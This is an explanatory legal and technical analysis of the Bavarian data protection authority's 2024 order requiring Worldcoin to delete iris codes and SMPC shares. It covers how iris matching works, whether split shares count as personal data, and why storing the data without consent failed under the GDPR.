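# The Bavarian data protection authority's December 2024 order to Worldcoin to delete iris data

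## How World ID uses iris data and what the order requires

World ID is a digital credential that lets a person show a website or app that they are human and have registered only once. This kind of evidence is called proof of personhood. Worldcoin, now renamed World, issues World ID and was co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI (Euronews, 2024). The project bases the proof on the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, because iris patterns differ from eye to eye and stay the same for life.

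In December 2024 the Bavarian State Office for Data Protection Supervision (BayLDA) found that the project was storing iris data in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It ordered the Worldcoin Foundation, the Cayman Islands body that decides how and why the project uses these data, to delete what it had collected since July 2023. The Foundation must also ask users for explicit consent and give them a way to have their data erased. The Foundation disputes that the stored data are personal data, and it argues that a system meant to admit each person once cannot let people remove their iris data whenever they like.

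### Registration, step by step

A new user starts with World App, a phone app that is also a wallet for the project's cryptocurrency, WLD. When it first runs, the app generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key can be shared with anyone. The app then shows the user a series of consent screens. BayLDA found that the user has to confirm being at least 18, accept the terms of use and agree to a "Biometric Data Consent Form". The user can also choose to let the company keep the raw pictures of the face and eyes for product development, which is supposed to spare the user a second visit if the company changes its algorithm.

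The app shows a QR code, which the user holds up to an Orb, a camera device the company built for this purpose. Software in the Orb checks that a real person is standing in front of it and is not wearing a contact lens with a manipulated iris pattern. The Orb then photographs the eyes and computes an iris code, a string of 0s and 1s, from the pattern of the iris. It uses a modified version of the standard technique, the Daugman algorithm, in which a mathematical filter sorts the points of the picture into four classes and derives the bits from them. The sorting discards some information by design, so that the code comes out much the same when the person looks into the camera from a slightly different angle.

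The Orb signs the iris code and sends it over an encrypted connection to the company's servers, which also receive the user's public key. The software there compares the new code with the data of everyone already registered. If it finds a match, it refuses the registration, discards the new code and makes the Orb give a visible and audible signal. If it finds none, it stores the new code and enters the public key, but not the iris code, on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

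From then on the user can prove membership without showing an iris to anyone. The app uses a zero-knowledge protocol, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the app proves, roughly, that the user holds the private key to one of the registered public keys, and the website does not learn which one.

Users also receive a fixed amount of WLD when they register, and further grants at intervals. A separate company, World Assets Limited, makes these payments voluntarily, and BayLDA noted that the terms of use do not oblige anyone in the project to make them. The payments give people a reason to register twice, and the Foundation cites that risk as a ground for keeping iris data.

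The consent form splits the use of the iris code into two parts. *Active comparison* means computing a newcomer's code and checking it against the codes of everyone already registered, and the form asks for consent to this. *Passive comparison* means keeping a registered person's code so that later applicants can be checked against it. The Foundation does not ask for consent to this and relies instead on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that permits the use of personal data without consent if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh those of the body using the data. The user's consent therefore covers only the check, which ends when the Orb reports the result, and not the storage, which begins at that moment and has no end date. When BayLDA examined the app, the deletion screen showed the iris code as an item that the user could not delete.

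### How the comparison finds a repeat registration

Two scans of one eye rarely give exactly the same code, so the software cannot simply look for an identical string. It counts the positions at which two codes differ, a number known as the Hamming distance, and divides by the number of positions compared. Ten bits are enough to show the principle:

| | Code | Bits that differ from the stored code | Distance |
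|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1011001110 | | |
| New scan of the same eye | 1011011110 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Scan of a different eye | 0010111010 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |

The software compares the distance with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, for example, the software would treat the applicant in the second row as already registered and the applicant in the third row as new.

The codes of two unrelated eyes should differ in about half their bits, a distance of 0.5, because the codes are independent and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness*, a 2023 study of irises in a West African database, reports a mean distance close to 0.5 across 1,357,128 comparisons between codes, and concludes that a distance below about 0.3 is extremely unlikely to come from different eyes. Ten bits would be far too few for this, since two strangers' codes would fall below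 0.3 by chance about once in 18 comparisons. World ID's codes have 12,800 bits, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a technical paper on the project's matching system. Each code comes with a mask that excludes faulty bits from the count, and the system checks both eyes.

A small distance therefore means that two codes come from the same eye. BayLDA reverses this in its description of the servers (paragraphs 146 to 148), where it treats a distance *below* the threshold as the sign of a new person. A system that worked this way would accept repeat applicants and reject new ones. The mistake is only in the description. BayLDA explains elsewhere in the decision that codes from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, and its legal reasoning does not depend on the faulty passage.

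The Foundation changed how it stores iris codes in May 2024. It says the servers no longer keep whole codes. They split each code into two random-looking sequences of numbers, called SMPC shares (for secure multiparty computation), and two companies hold one share each. The companies can still compare codes by each computing part of the distance between two codes and adding the parts together.

### The parties, and why a Bavarian authority led the case

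The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A party's duties depend on whether it is a *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, or a *processor*, which handles them on the controller's instructions. The authority addressed its order to the Worldcoin Foundation because the foundation has been the controller for the iris data since 24 July 2023, the day the cryptocurrency launched.

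Two companies work for the Foundation as processors, and each holds one set of shares. Worldcoin Europe GmbH, formerly ZipCode GmbH, is the Foundation's wholly owned subsidiary in Munich. Tools for Humanity GmbH, in Erlangen, belongs to Tools for Humanity Corp, the American company that developed the system. Tools for Humanity is the controller only for the operation of World App. The Orb operators are independent contractors who, according to the project's website, are paid in WLD.

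Under the EU's one-stop shop, an organisation that handles personal data across several EU countries normally answers to a single *lead authority*, the one responsible for the place where it has its main or only EU establishment. The Foundation's is Worldcoin Europe GmbH, which moved from Erlangen to Munich in summer 2024. Both cities are in Bavaria, where BayLDA supervises the private sector.

BayLDA's role as lead authority could be challenged under a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The opinion held that a company has no main establishment in the EU if decisions about its data are taken elsewhere, and that the one-stop shop then does not apply. The Foundation is based in the Cayman Islands. BayLDA replied that the opinion concerns companies with several EU establishments, where one must be chosen as the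 main one, and that no choice is needed when there is only one. It cited a footnote in which the Board treated single establishments separately. The footnote supports BayLDA's reading but does not quite settle the question. The other authorities nevertheless accepted BayLDA's role. Portugal's authority, which had imposed a 90-day ban on the project's collection of biometric data, recognised BayLDA as lead authority in July 2024, as DataGuidance reported. EDPB (2024) lists authorities from 20 other countries as concerned in the decision.

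### From the first inquiry to the announcement

BayLDA noticed Worldcoin at the end of 2022 because of press coverage. It opened its investigation in April 2023, after the French authority had asked for information but before anyone had complained. It began by requesting the project's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of a planned use of data and the safeguards against them. After the launch in July, the authority investigated in more detail, and in September 2023 it inspected both companies in Erlangen. In a letter dated 23 December 2023, it told the project that the iris codes were not adequately protected.

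In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, temporarily ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data in the country. When the order expired, the company made a binding commitment not to operate in Spain until the Bavarian authority reached a final decision, according to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024).

BayLDA circulated a first preliminary draft on 30 April 2024. Spain and Portugal commented, and the Foundation answered in two letters in May, the same month it introduced the shares. BayLDA sent the Foundation a second draft on 6 June. In BayLDA's view, the Foundation's reply of 26 June largely repeated its earlier arguments. The Foundation did add a point about contractual penalties for merging the shares, and it complained about the deadlines. Further questions and answers followed until October.

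The decision is usually dated 19 December 2024, the day it was announced, and BayLDA's president, Michael Will, spoke that day of "today's decision". The EDPB's public register, *Final One Stop Shop Decisions*, dates it 13 December. That must be right, since the order requires the deletion of data for a period ending on 13 December, and the company had already received the order by the 19th.

### What the Foundation has to do

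The order has 36 numbered points. Most come in pairs, one for iris codes and one for SMPC shares. Every deadline for a substantive step runs from the day the decision becomes *definitive*, meaning no longer open to ordinary appeal.

| Requirement | Point for iris codes | Point for SMPC shares | Deadline | Threatened payment per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimand for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024 | I | none | none | none |
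| Delete data collected from 24 July 2023 to 13 December 2024 | II | X | one week | EUR 50,000 |
| Halt passive comparison until consent and an erasure route are in place | VIII | XVI | one week | EUR 50,000 |
| Give users a way to have their data erased | VI | XIV | one month | EUR 50,000 |
| Obtain explicit consent to passive comparison | IV | XII | two months | EUR 50,000 |
| Report in writing on each of these steps | III, V, VII, IX | XI, XIII, XV, XVII | one week after each step | EUR 5,000 |

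The reprimand is the mildest measure BayLDA used. It concerns the security risk of storing codes in plain text, where anyone who gets into the database can read them. BayLDA thought a reprimand was enough because the Foundation had responded to criticism and was improving its protection.

BayLDA ordered the deletion because it held that passive comparison was unlawful, since users had not consented to it and the Foundation's interests did not outweigh theirs. Under the GDPR, a controller must erase data that it processes unlawfully, even if no user has asked. Better security alone would therefore not have allowed the Foundation to keep the stored data. Future consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, as the GDPR always requires, and also explicit, because the data are biometric and are used to single out a person.

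The halt on passive comparison is temporary. It would last one month and three weeks if the Foundation deleted the old data on time and then took all the time allowed for the other changes. After that, the Foundation would be required to obtain consent for any processing.

The Foundation objected that it could only meet such deadlines by starting work before the decision was final, which would weaken its right to defend itself. BayLDA rejected this argument because the data are all stored on Amazon's cloud servers and don't have to be searched for, and because the GDPR already requires controllers to have working erasure procedures. It held that the Foundation could reasonably be expected to make some preparations during the appeal period, as long as they involved nothing irreversible. The Foundation had also misread the deadline for consent as one month.

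Point II orders the deletion of the iris codes as a precaution, because BayLDA had not been able to verify the Foundation's claim that they no longer existed. In May 2024 BayLDA had little more evidence than a set of slides and the contracts with the two processors. The Foundation's letters also give different dates for the erasure, 15 May according to BayLDA's summary of the May letters and 8 May according to the letter of 23 October. Point II applies only "insofar as" the Foundation still processes the codes for passive comparison. Point X, on the shares, has no such condition, so it is the one that matters if the Foundation's account is true.

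The threatened penalty payments total EUR 440,000, made up of eight of EUR 50,000, the top of the ordinary statutory range, and eight of EUR 5,000. Under Bavarian enforcement law, a penalty payment is a means of pressure. It falls due only if the Foundation fails to carry out the point of the order to which it is attached, unlike a fine, which punishes a breach that has already happened.

### Two common errors about the order

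The order gives the Foundation one week to delete the data and one month to provide users with a way to request erasure. Both periods start when the decision becomes definitive, so neither has a fixed calendar date. The company has appealed, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*. Several reports mistakenly said the Foundation had to delete everything by 19 January 2025. Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals* (2024), for example, counted one month from the day of the announcement. The mistake probably came from BayLDA's English press release, *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), in which the month runs from the decision "taking effect". A reader could easily take that to mean immediately. The German original, *Erste Ergebnisse der Worldcoin-Untersuchung* (2024), uses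 *Bestandskraft*, the legal term for a decision that has become definitive.

The deletion order covers iris codes and shares. It does not cover the raw images that some users agreed to hand over, or any data from before 24 July 2023. "All biometric data" is therefore too broad a description, as is the report in Escudé Macià (2024), *Iris-scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data*, that everything collected in Spain had to be deleted.

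Points II and X of the order cover all iris codes and shares collected "in the context of the activities" of Worldcoin Europe GmbH, regardless of where the servers are, in a period that ends on the date of the decision. ID Tech, a trade news site, understated this scope by describing the data to be deleted as codes gathered during 2023, which leaves out nearly a year. BayLDA expected the Foundation to lose "a large proportion" of the iris codes it had collected to date.

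### What BayLDA left for later

BayLDA confined the order to what it could already judge. Its investigation did not cover the testing of the system before 24 July 2023, for which Tools for Humanity was responsible and not the Foundation. It reserved a number of other matters for separate proceedings:

- Whether to impose a fine. BayLDA remarked that the insecure storage of several million people's iris codes for almost a year was not a breach so minor as to rule one out from the start.
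- Individual complaints from users. None had arrived when the investigation began, but by December 2024 there were many.
- The protection of minors, including whether the age confirmation in the app is enough.
- The impact assessment, and whether the project broke the rules on it when it began processing data.
- The validity of the consent to active comparison. BayLDA already had doubts about this: a form that asks for consent at the start suggests to users that they keep control of their iris data, when in fact they lose it on registration.
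- The security of the SMPC system, which BayLDA had seen only in outline. The security of the Orb and of World App also awaits a separate audit.

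## Whether stored iris codes and their split versions are personal data

The reprimand concerns the iris codes that the Foundation kept in plain text until May 2024. The GDPR requires security that fits the risk to the people concerned, and BayLDA held that storing the codes in plain text did not meet this requirement (paragraphs 410 to 439).

BayLDA described several ways a stolen iris code could be misused, even with no name attached. A thief could sometimes calculate fragments of the iris image from the code. These fragments might reveal an illness such as a melanoma of the eye, or be good enough to produce a working code for another biometric system, though BayLDA thought both possible only in individual cases or under certain circumstances. A thief could also link records about the same person by comparing stolen codes with another system's codes. This only requires the two systems to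 produce similar codes from the same eye, and Worldcoin's algorithm is a variant of the standard one. Finally, someone could enter a stolen code in a search system for wanted criminals, perhaps in a country where the person it came from has no way to challenge it.

BayLDA judged these risks over about 80 years because people can register at 18 and keep the same eyes for life, though this figure is generous, since it takes an 18-year-old to 98. People cannot replace their eyes as they would a leaked password. The long period let BayLDA count dangers that may not exist yet, such as a legal change giving government agencies access to what could become the world's largest privately run biometric database.

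BayLDA concluded that firewalls, two-factor authentication and access rules could not be enough, even if the Foundation ran them well. It noted that attackers get past such barriers at some company in Bavaria almost every day. Encrypting the database helps if someone steals a hard drive or a backup, but the codes are still unencrypted in the memory of Amazon's servers while the software compares them, and the system runs around the clock. None of these measures helps against a government order to hand over codes that the Foundation itself can read.

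The data themselves therefore had to be protected, so that an intruder who got past every other safeguard still could not read the codes. BayLDA named some methods that could achieve this: homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted; Bloom filters, which discard enough information to make reconstruction very unlikely; and SMPC, which the Foundation now uses, if the design and implementation are good enough.

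The Foundation replied that its safeguards went far beyond the relevant standards for industry and public bodies, and that a large-scale theft of codes was unrealistic. BayLDA objected that the Foundation had not described any specific attack. The two sides were partly addressing different issues. BayLDA's complaint was that the codes would be readable once encryption and access control failed, which can be true even if a company exceeds the usual standard for both. The Foundation also argued that hackers who got in could not attribute a code to anyone, which is a claim about whether the codes are personal data at all.

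### How the first SMPC system compared codes

BayLDA puts the switch to SMPC at 15 May 2024, the day the Worldcoin Foundation announced it. If the switch happened on 8 May, as the Foundation later said, plain-text storage ended about a week earlier than BayLDA assumed in its reprimand.

The system that BayLDA assessed was version 1, which the project regarded as an interim solution (paragraphs 201 to 220). Once the Orb had sent in a new iris code, the registration continued as follows:

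1. Tools for Humanity GmbH calculated a *partial distance* between the new code and each share in its database. It then passed the new code on to Worldcoin Europe GmbH.
2. Worldcoin Europe GmbH did the same with its own shares and sent its partial distances back.
3. Tools for Humanity GmbH added the two partial distances for each registered person. If it found no match, the software split the new code and each company stored one share.

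Both companies therefore still received every applicant's code in plain text, although they no longer kept it in that form.

A four-bit example shows how two companies can compare codes that neither of them holds. It uses arithmetic modulo 16, in which numbers wrap around after 15, so 16 becomes 0 and 17 becomes 1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
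| First share | 5 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Second share | 12 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| New code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In each position, the two shares add up to the stored bit. In position 1, for instance, 5 + 12 = 17, which is 1. One share alone reveals nothing about the bit. A company that sees only the 5 cannot tell whether the other share is 12, which would make the bit 1, or 11, which would make it 0.

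To find the distance, start with the number of 1s in the new code, as if each of them were a mismatch. Then correct for the 1s in the stored code: subtract one where the new code also has a 1, and add one where it has a 0. The weights in the last row do this. Because the correction is only a weighted sum, each company can calculate it on its own share:

- First share: −5 + 9 + 2 − 14 = −8, which is 8 modulo 16.
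- Second share: −12 + 7 + 15 − 3 = 7.
- Total: 8 + 7, plus 2 for the two 1s in the new code, makes 17, which is 1 modulo 16.

The codes do differ in exactly one position. The software has found the correct distance, and with it the match, without rejoining the shares.

Someone who could submit codes of their own choosing could still use the totals to work out a stored code. For example, if the code (0,0,0,0) gave a distance of 3 and (1,0,0,0) gave 2, the first stored bit would have to be 1. Repeating this for each position would recover the whole code without rejoining the shares. A ban on merging shares would therefore not prevent this attack, though the Orb's signature on genuine codes is an obstacle to it.

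### The Foundation's case

The central question in the dispute is when a person counts as "identifiable" under the GDPR. The test in Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the articles, covers all means that the controller *or another person* is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling them out. It takes account of cost, time and technology.

The Foundation's strongest argument is that nobody has the means to identify a person from an iris code. It does not link the codes to names or World IDs, and nobody can reconstruct an iris from a code. To find a known person's code, an outsider would need an Orb, with its high-resolution infrared cameras, and an algorithm that the project does not publish. Ordinary photographs contain too little detail. The Foundation says that since the switch to SMPC it has had only shares of the codes, which it cannot recombine because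 its contracts forbid this and set a penalty. It also considers it implausible that an attacker could get past Amazon's security and break into both databases.

The Foundation relied on *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on whether dynamic IP addresses are personal data. The Court held that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it is practically impossible because it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. On this reading, the shares are anonymised and the GDPR does not apply to them.

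### BayLDA's answer on whole iris codes

BayLDA held that an iris code is personal data even without a name attached, because the code is itself an identifier (paragraphs 283 to 337). By contrast, a favourite colour or an account balance becomes personal data only if someone can connect it to an identifier. An iris code distinguishes one person from everyone else, and the Foundation uses it to do so before granting or refusing a registration and a payment. The code is personal data even if nobody can reconstruct the iris from it, as long as the Foundation can generate the code from an iris.

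On this view *Breyer* is irrelevant. A dynamic IP address changes from one connection to another, so an expired address leads to a person only with the help of further records, whereas an iris code does not expire. BayLDA added that the Foundation would fail the *Breyer* test anyway, since no law prohibits it from connecting a code to a person. The GDPR itself cannot be that law, because the reasoning would be circular: if the GDPR's ban on identification made the data non-personal, the GDPR would not apply. The fact that a thief would be acting illegally does not make the data non-personal either, since otherwise personal data would stop being personal once stolen.

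BayLDA is less convincing on photographs. It asserts that someone could obtain an iris code from pictures or videos on social media if the resolution and angle are good enough, but it cites no experiment, and the Foundation disagrees. BayLDA's case does not depend on this claim, though, because the Foundation has the Orbs and the algorithm and can compute the code of any known person who stands in front of an Orb. BayLDA also gave little weight to the secrecy of the algorithm, which it called "security through obscurity". An employee could leak the algorithm or a hacker could steal it, and even a rough copy might be enough, because two codes only have to be similar to match.

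### Two arguments about the shares

BayLDA makes two separate arguments about the shares (paragraphs 338 to 380), one about what the Foundation uses them for and the other about who controls them. Better cryptography could weaken the argument about control but would not affect the one about purpose.

BayLDA held that it is irrelevant whether anyone can merge the shares (paragraph 357). The Foundation's purpose in keeping them is to recognise people who have already registered, which it does every day. The system now calculates two partial results instead of a single result, but the outcome is the same. BayLDA considers it contradictory to process data to single people out while maintaining that the data are not personal.

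BayLDA's argument from purpose would apply to any number of shares and any form of encryption, as long as the system could still detect a repeat registration. BayLDA relies on CJEU case law under which information is personal if its content, purpose or effect links it to an *identifiable* person. That test presupposes that someone can identify the person, so purpose alone cannot settle the question. BayLDA addresses this by treating recognition as identification. On its view, establishing that an eye has registered before singles out its owner, even if nobody knows the owner's name. Recital 26 supports this well because it refers to singling out. It is less clear who does the singling out if no party can do it alone. That question hardly arose in version 1, because the Foundation instructed everyone involved.

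BayLDA also held that the Foundation could restore the original codes without much effort, which makes the shares pseudonymised data at most. Both companies are the Foundation's processors and must follow its instructions. BayLDA compared the arrangement to two databases that the Foundation runs itself but assigns to different employees. The contractual ban and penalty do not change this, since the Foundation can amend its instructions unilaterally and release a company from the penalty. The parties have no opposing interests that would make them hold each other to the ban, least of all the Foundation and its own subsidiary. The published decision omits most of the contract terms, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the ban was.

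Other people might also obtain both shares. BayLDA took skilled attackers into account because the project holds biometric data on several million people and wants to expand to almost every country, though it does not think authorities should always do so. It pointed to hackers who had stolen a master key to Microsoft's cloud. Amazon, which hosted both databases, had signed only its standard data processing terms, which included no penalty for merging shares. A government could also demand the shares. The contracts require every such demand to be challenged unless the Foundation concludes after careful assessment that it is lawful.

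The result depends on the set-up. In paragraph 361, BayLDA accepted that it may be different if a third party, independent of the Foundation, processed some of the shares on its own authority. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from purpose, because independent parties could recognise a returning user just as well. BayLDA's annual report, *14. Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025), raises the same difficulty by announcing that the authority would examine whether anonymous storage using SMPC could release the company from the duty to delete. There would be little to examine if purpose alone decided the matter.

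### The 2025 judgment on pseudonymised data

The CJEU ruled again on the definition of personal data on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments about possible compensation. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to them. The SRB sent comments to a third party. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform the people concerned. A lower EU court annulled that finding, and the CJEU overturned the annulment.

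The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the party that receives them (Jones Day, *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision*, 2025). Whether they are depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). Lawyers call this the *relative* approach because the same data can be personal for one body and not for another. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in identical terms (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

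BayLDA wrote that pseudonymised data are personal data (paragraph 344) without adding for whom, which now looks too broad. After *EDPS v SRB*, a company that holds one share and has no realistic way to get the other has a good argument that its share is not personal data *for that company*. This argument does not help the Foundation in version 1, because the Foundation was more like the SRB, which kept the means of linking the codes to people, than like the outside recipient. BayLDA worded its conclusion on biometric data more narrowly, as a statement about what the shares are for the Foundation (paragraph 354).

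Jones Day notes that the Court also held that the duty to inform people applies when their data is collected. By the same logic, the Foundation would have to fully inform users when the Orb scans their eyes, regardless of how it splits the codes afterwards.

A proposed change to the GDPR could go further. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which BayLDA's *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) dates to 19 November 2025, would add a relative definition of personal data, under which information is not personal data for a body that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The proposal would also allow biometric checks of a person's identity if the data, or the means needed for the check, remain under that person's sole control. The new definition would help a company that holds a single share more than it would help the Foundation. The biometric exception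 would not cover passive comparison, because users do not control the shares. The proposal does not bind BayLDA or a court unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

### Who holds the shares now

The project has changed its system at least twice since version 1. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a security audit completed three weeks before the Bavarian decision, covers version 2, which splits the data among three parties instead of two and uses a different sharing method. In 2025 the project launched what it calls anonymized multi-party computation (AMPC), which removes the need to submit iris codes and avoids plain-text Hamming distances, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). If it works as described, AMPC fixes two weaknesses in version 1, where both companies saw each applicant's code and Tools for Humanity saw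 the distances from which someone could work out a stored code.

The change of operators matters more for the argument from control. Neither the Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node in the new system, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The operators are the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and a research centre at UC Berkeley. Coinlive also lists a Peruvian university among the participants.

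This comes much closer to the independent third party in paragraph 361. But BayLDA required the third party to act *on its own authority*, so being a separate organisation is not enough. A university that processes shares on the Foundation's instructions is still a processor. If the operators do decide for themselves, they may become controllers, with their own GDPR duties wherever the shares count as personal data. Biometric Update describes Nethermind as storing the anonymised iris data in a database. If that means one company stores all the shares, the shares are less separated than the list of operators suggests.

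The argument from purpose applies to AMPC as it did to version 1, because the system still has to recognise a previously registered eye. World ID had verified nearly 18 million people by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Taceo Network enables private shared state for hosting sensitive parts of workflow*.

BayLDA does not appear to have published an assessment of version 2 or of AMPC. It had planned to examine the SMPC system in 2025, but neither the table of contents nor the index of its report for that year has an entry on Worldcoin.

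## Whether a one-person-one-ID system may keep iris data without consent

If iris codes and shares are personal data, the Foundation needs a legal ground for keeping them. Users had consented only to active comparison, and the Foundation relied on its legitimate interest for passive comparison. This made the right to withdraw consent almost useless, because withdrawal could have an effect only between ticking the box in the app and visiting an Orb, a period BayLDA put at a few minutes to a few days.

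BayLDA called the Foundation's split of the processing artificial, since the Foundation did not ask users' permission for the longer and riskier part (paragraphs 553 to 563). Because users also received WLD tokens for registering, the authority had the impression that the Foundation wanted to buy their iris codes, but EU law does not treat personal data as a commodity.

### The Foundation's reasons for keeping the data

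The Foundation argued that joining is voluntary and that people who join choose a system that admits each person once. It said the system would lose its point if they could delete their data and register again, and that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. It also argued that storage benefits others by helping websites keep out bots and fraudsters, and compared it to biometric access control at a secure building. It denied having commercial aims and said that comparing codes in a database posed no high risk to users.

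BayLDA replied that the Foundation contradicted itself by calling the project voluntary while insisting on storage regardless of the user's will (paragraphs 573 to 579). The two positions can be consistent, because people can freely accept a condition that binds them later, as they do when they sign a lease. A stronger objection is that consent under the GDPR can always be withdrawn. The Foundation therefore needs a legal basis other than consent, and its use of iris data must fall outside Article 9, the GDPR's rule on especially sensitive data.

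### Identifying someone without knowing their name

Article 9 prohibits the use of certain kinds of data, such as health data, unless a listed exception applies. It covers biometric data only if the purpose is "uniquely identifying a natural person". The Foundation said that it does not know who its users are and only sorts them into "new human user" and "existing human user". BayLDA answered by separating three uses of biometric data, with the help of definitions in the EU's AI Act (paragraphs 448 to 501):

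| Use | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares a new scan with one stored record | A phone checks that a face is its owner's |
| Identification | Compares a new scan with many stored records | World ID looks for an applicant among all registered users |
| Categorisation | Reads a characteristic directly from the scan | A camera sorts people by eye colour |

To sort people into "new" and "existing", software has to compare each iris with stored records, because the iris alone doesn't show which category a person belongs to. The comparison works only because every iris is different, whereas sorting people by eye colour does not rely on that difference.

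The EDPB's guidelines on video cameras support BayLDA's position. In one example, a shopkeeper uses face recognition to show returning customers tailored advertising. The EDPB regards this as unique identification even though the shopkeeper does not know the customers' names. The guidelines also require an exception under Article 9 for people who are not in the database, because the system has to scan them to check. Another example concerns access to a building, so the Foundation's own comparison weakens its case.

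The drafting history of Article 9 does not help the Foundation much either. The European Parliament wanted the article to cover biometric data. The Council, which represents the member states, proposed adding the words about unique identification, and its Presidency explained that these would exclude "simple authentication". That exclusion might cover a phone that checks its owner's face, but probably not World ID, which searches millions of records.

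The Foundation could rely more on the AI Act, which defines biometric identification as recognition "for the purpose of establishing the identity of a natural person". A system that detects only that someone has registered before establishes their identity in a very limited sense. BayLDA held that this is enough for identification, as it had when it classed the codes as personal data. The shopkeeper example in the EDPB guidelines supports this reading, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

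### Why legitimate interest was not enough

If Article 9 applies, the Foundation cannot rely on legitimate interest, which is not among the article's exceptions. BayLDA considered explicit consent the only exception that could fit, and users had not given it for storage. This was enough to make the storage unlawful. The authority also assessed the storage under Article 6, which lists the grounds for using any personal data, sensitive or not, so its conclusion would stand even if a court held that Article 9 did not apply.

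Under Article 6, a legitimate interest justifies processing only if the processing is necessary for it and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it (paragraphs 523 to 613). BayLDA accepted that the Foundation has a legitimate interest in not paying the same person twice, and that websites have one in keeping out bots and people they have banned. It did not accept the project's wider aims as grounds in themselves. A private body cannot rely on the general public's interest in a safer internet unless this overlaps with a specific interest of its own or of a third party. Greater privacy and access to the global economy are benefits to registered users, and a controller cannot cite people's own interests as a reason to use their data against their will.

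The Foundation failed the necessity test because BayLDA saw less intrusive ways to protect the interests it accepted. It thought temporary storage was enough to prevent repeated payments. As for bots, it pointed out that a person who leaves and rejoins still has only one World ID at a time. Her stored data prevent a second registration while she is registered, and she gives up her World ID when she leaves. Leaving and rejoining therefore doesn't help a bot operator who needs thousands of valid IDs at once.

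The Foundation also lost on the balance of interests. BayLDA reasoned that if preventing repeat registrations justified storage, the Foundation could keep the data for as long as the project exists, and users would have no say. It added that an average user does not expect a website to use her iris data to enforce bans. It also cited a CJEU judgment of January 2024, under which even the fight against crime does not justify storing biometric data without limit. A private body enforcing terms of use could hardly have wider powers. Comparing iris data can also harm someone who has never registered, since a false match could shut her out of every service that requires a World ID.

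BayLDA also objected to the Foundation's insecure storage of the codes. The switch to shares has weakened that objection, and the use of independent operators may weaken the related objection to central storage. The loss of control, however, does not depend on how the Foundation stores the data.

The duty to erase unlawfully held data has an exception for data that a controller needs for legal claims, but BayLDA read it narrowly, requiring a link to specific proceedings and not just the possibility of a dispute (paragraphs 624 to 627). The authority found a separate breach of the right to erasure because users could not request erasure.

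### How a banned user could return

The hardest case for BayLDA is one that the project itself raised in a video conference. Suppose that a forum accepts only people with a World ID and bans a user for harassment:

1. When she joined, her app gave the forum a *nullifier*, a code that lets the forum recognise her World ID without learning who she is. Other services receive different nullifiers.
2. The forum blocks her nullifier. She cannot get around the ban with a new email address, because her World ID would produce the same nullifier again.
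3. She has her iris data deleted and visits an Orb. The software finds no match and registers her as a new person.
4. Her new World ID produces a new nullifier, so the forum lets her in.

She has never had more than one valid World ID, yet she has escaped the ban. BayLDA proposed that before deleting a person's iris data, the Foundation should ask the connected services whether they have blocked that person (paragraphs 604 to 608). The Foundation would delete the data unless a service had blocked the person, in which case keeping the data against the person's will would be necessary to enforce the ban. BayLDA says that keeping everyone's data for this purpose puts all users under general suspicion. Its argument on necessity is good, because storing the data of someone whom no service has banned does nothing to enforce bans.

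But the proposal only covers Article 6. The Foundation would also need an exception under Article 9 to keep a banned user's data, and BayLDA did not name one. The user has withdrawn her consent, and the exception for legal claims would not apply on BayLDA's narrow reading, because a forum ban is not normally a legal proceeding. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to criminal investigations, because if fighting crime does not justify unlimited storage, a forum ban should not either.

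When BayLDA announced the decision, its president promised all users "the unrestricted opportunity to enforce their right to erasure", and made no exception for users whom a service has banned. This promise fits Article 9 better than the proposal does. The order requires the Foundation only to obtain explicit consent and provide a way to have data erased, not to introduce the query. On a strict reading, a banned user may therefore have her data deleted and come back, and the forum has to find another way to keep her out.

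### Whether the query would work

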